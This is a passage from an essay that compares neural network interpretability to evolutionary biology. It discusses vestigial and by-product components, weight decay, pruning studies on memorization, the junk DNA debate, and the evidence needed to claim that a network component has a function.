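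The reply does not cover by-products, because they never had a use where they appear. Telling a by-product from a vestige usually requires a record of the past. *Phenotypic spandrel* (2015), a study of how immune cells detect foreign molecules, notes that biologists can rarely be sure a trait is a by-product without detailed historical data, but can watch by-products arise in simulated evolution. Network training is similar to the simulation in that researchers can save as many checkpoints as storage allows and rerun the training with one thing changed.

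### Longer training and relaxed selection

Another reply is that longer training would remove leftovers. This is often true of a single leftover under weight decay, but the rest of the network also keeps changing, so longer training can produce new leftovers while it removes old ones. Even if a network trained for longer had no leftovers, that would be no reason to assume that the components of the existing network are useful.

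Biologists say that selection on a trait has relaxed when the trait no longer affects survival or reproduction. Mutations that damage the trait then do no harm, so they can accumulate until it stops working, even if keeping it takes no resources. If the trait takes a lot of resources to build or maintain, selection also favors individuals in which it is smaller.

Only selection against the burden of keeping an unused structure has a close counterpart in networks. Training is random in that each step uses a different batch of examples, but this randomness affects a weight only through the gradient, which is zero if the component has no influence on the loss. So without weight decay, an unused component does not decay by itself the way an unused gene does, however long training runs.

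### Rare inputs

The hardest reply to dismiss is that apparent leftovers are useful on inputs the researcher did not test. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) found such a case in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*. They attached an on-off switch to every attention head in three language models. With the models' weights frozen, they trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on Wikipedia text. With 729 of its 1,200 heads turned off, GPT-2-XL predicted new Wikipedia text slightly better than before.

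They then tested the pruned model on 5,540 passages from its training data that it could recite before pruning, meaning that it could continue a 32-token opening with exactly the next 32 tokens. After pruning, it could recite only 473. On these passages, the average lead of the top-scoring token over the runner-up fell from 7.68 to 3.86. On other passages, it fell only from 2.02 to 1.76.

Perfect recitation of 32 tokens is easy to disrupt. If errors were independent, an error rate of about 7% per token would produce the whole drop, and removing random heads also damages recitation. The smaller Pythia model provides a better comparison. It recited 2,875 of 20,000 passages without its 396 dispensable heads and 4,326 without 396 random heads, even though removing the random heads harmed its predictions of ordinary text far more. The heads that looked redundant on Wikipedia were therefore more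 important for recitation than typical heads.

Reciting training text lowers the training loss, so at least some of these heads were useful by the standard used in training. A different set of heads looked redundant when Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the switches on a different benchmark.

Results for single weights are less consistent. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) removed the smallest weights from pretrained models and found that performance fell first on difficult tasks. On a multiple-choice exam, one model could lose up to 14% of its weights without harm if the prompt contained five worked examples, but not if it contained none. Yin and colleagues conclude that small weights hold knowledge needed for difficult tasks. But small weights occur throughout working neurons and heads, so removing them does not test whether any whole component is idle.

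*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that features that fire rarely survived weight pruning much better than features that fire often, where "survived" means that a similar feature could be found again in the pruned model. This seems to count against the idea that the removed weights had mainly served rare inputs. But whether a feature survived did not predict how much it affected the output.

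The training pressure on a component puts some limit on how rarely it can be used. Under plain gradient descent, the benefit that keeps a component at its size is an average over all tokens, so if the component is active on only a fraction p of them, the benefit on those tokens has to be 1/p times as large. In the earlier example, enlarging a component by 1% lowers the average loss by a millionth. If the component acted on one token in 10,000, the enlargement would have to lower the loss on that token by 0.01, which is believable. If it acted on only one token in a million, the loss on that token would have to fall by 1, which is too much to be believable. Adam loosens this limit considerably because it enlarges small gradients, so the reply that a component is useful on rare inputs is harder to rule out.

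Anyone who relies on this reply should therefore say which inputs the component helps with, so that others can test the claim. Otherwise no experiment could count against it, because there are always more inputs to try.

### Activity, function and junk DNA

Biologists face the same problem with the human genome. Only about 1.5% of mammalian DNA codes for proteins, and many biologists regard most of the rest as junk. According to *Splendor and misery of adaptation*, the usual objection is that nearly all of this supposed junk has undiscovered "cryptic functions."

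In 2012 a large project called ENCODE seemed to support the objection. It assigned a function to 80.4% of human DNA because that DNA showed biochemical activity, such as being copied into RNA. *On causal roles and selected effects* calls this bad logic. The fact that working genes show such activity doesn't imply that everything showing it is a working gene, especially in something as noisy as a cell. Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014) argue in *Distinguishing between "Function" and "Effect" in Genome Biology* that all genomic structures have effects but only some have functions. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* gives the example of a car accident in which the hood injures a pedestrian, although that is not the hood's purpose.

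A good way to measure the noise is to look at DNA that cannot have a function in the cell. The blog Sandwalk (2025) reports that small pieces of random DNA show ENCODE-style activity, and describes a larger test on human cells that carry 35 million base pairs of plant DNA. *Pervasive transcription in the human genome exceeds background noise* (Adey, Maddock and colleagues, 2026) reports that human DNA is copied into RNA more than noise alone would explain. Sandwalk (2026) objects that most of the RNA copies are scarce and short-lived and come from sequences that evolution has not conserved. Both could be right, because activity above noise is not evidence that the organism benefits.

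In networks, the counterpart of biochemical activity is a neuron that fires or information that a probe can read out, and the counterpart of random DNA is an untrained network. Biderman and colleagues point out that two popular methods for interpreting networks, sparse autoencoders and saliency maps, produce plausible-looking results even on networks with random weights. Even a pattern that appears only after training could be a vestige or a by-product.

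Geneticists also ask whether evolution has conserved particular sequences, because selection tends to preserve those that matter. The closest equivalent for networks is to train several from different starting weights and see what recurs. But recurrence can be a misleading sign of usefulness. Every network trained on modular addition needs some key frequencies, but the particular frequencies differ from run to run. A by-product of the architecture would recur in every run without being useful.

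The remaining disagreement is over what to assume without evidence. *Genomic indicators of gene function* describes junk as the null hypothesis, so researchers have to demonstrate a function. For networks, the sensible assumption depends on the training run. It is reasonable to assume that a large component is useful after dozens of half-lives of weight decay, but not that a pretrained feature is useful after a brief fine-tuning.

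### Connections that may never have helped

Parts of a network can be large and harmful even though training acted on every weight. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and calculated how strongly each token and feature directly affects every other. This gave about 331 million connections, which they call virtual weights. All of them pass through a residual stream of 256 numbers, so training cannot adjust each one separately.

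The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raised the score of "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Raising the score of a token that is never correct can only make the correct one less likely, so this connection cannot have lowered the training loss at any point when it was positive. We can establish this from the training data alone, without checkpoints. The connection is a by-product of fitting many useful connections into a small space.

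Such cases are common among the virtual weights. Removing the least influential 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and fewer than half of a random sample helped on average. The model was trained without weight decay and its loss was still falling when training ended, so longer or different training might have left fewer such cases. But even if training had converged, the argument from training pressure would not apply to virtual weights, because it concerns the parameters that training adjusts. A researcher who explains a network in terms of other units cannot assume that each one has a use.

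### Where the comparison with evolution breaks down

Weight decay is an explicit penalty that someone chose, and it applies to a weight regardless of what the weight does. Organisms have no such uniform penalty. The disadvantage of keeping a trait depends on the energy and materials it uses, and may be too small for selection to act on. It is therefore fairly easy to calculate how fast an unused structure disappears from a network, while in biology this usually has to be measured.

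Evolution also works on a population. Selection compares whole organisms, so a useless gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. Ordinary training works on one network and calculates a separate gradient for every weight, which should make this less common. But when a weight serves several purposes, a useless effect can persist because the same weight also does something useful, as happens with the virtual weights.

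Another difference, according to *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025), is that evolution keeps generating new variation on top of existing structures, whereas training selects once from the large variety in the random starting weights. This contrast fits Wild and Anderson's suggestion that a wide layer needs its extra neurons as candidates for selection. But the account understates how much gradient descent can change a component. For example, some induction heads turned into function vector heads.

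Finally, training cannot remove a neuron the way evolution can remove an organ, because a network has a fixed number of neurons. It can only shrink a neuron's weights to near zero, so an unused neuron counts against the adaptationist reading only if its weights are still sizable.

### Claims with and without a training history

The evidence a researcher needs depends on which claim about a component is at stake.

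| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It responds to a certain pattern | The finished network |
| Training produced this response | The finished network and an untrained copy |
| The network uses it now, on certain inputs | Ablation in the finished network on those inputs |
| The training loss currently favors keeping it | The finished network and the training data |
| It once lowered the loss | Ablation at an earlier checkpoint |
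| The network needed it in order to learn something else | Training runs in which researchers suppress or delay it |
| It is there because it lowered the loss | Training runs in which researchers change the signal that built it |

A researcher can test whether a component currently helps keep the loss low by calculating w · ∇L over a large sample of the training data. A clearly negative value means that the loss would rise if the component shrank slightly. Nobody seems to have measured this for suspected vestiges, although it requires only the usual gradient calculation. The sixth frequency in the modular addition network would be a good first case to test.

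The last claim in the table, the adaptationist reading, is the hardest to establish. A component that lowers the loss now can have arisen for another reason, for example as a by-product that later became useful. Ablating it at every checkpoint would show when it was useful but not what caused it to form. Rofin and colleagues came closest to answering that question by tracing features of their Othello network to different parts of the training signal.

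Outside researchers can rarely test the historical claims on large commercial models. As Saphra notes in Quanta Magazine, companies that give access to a model's internals seldom release intermediate checkpoints, and access to more than one training run is rarer still.
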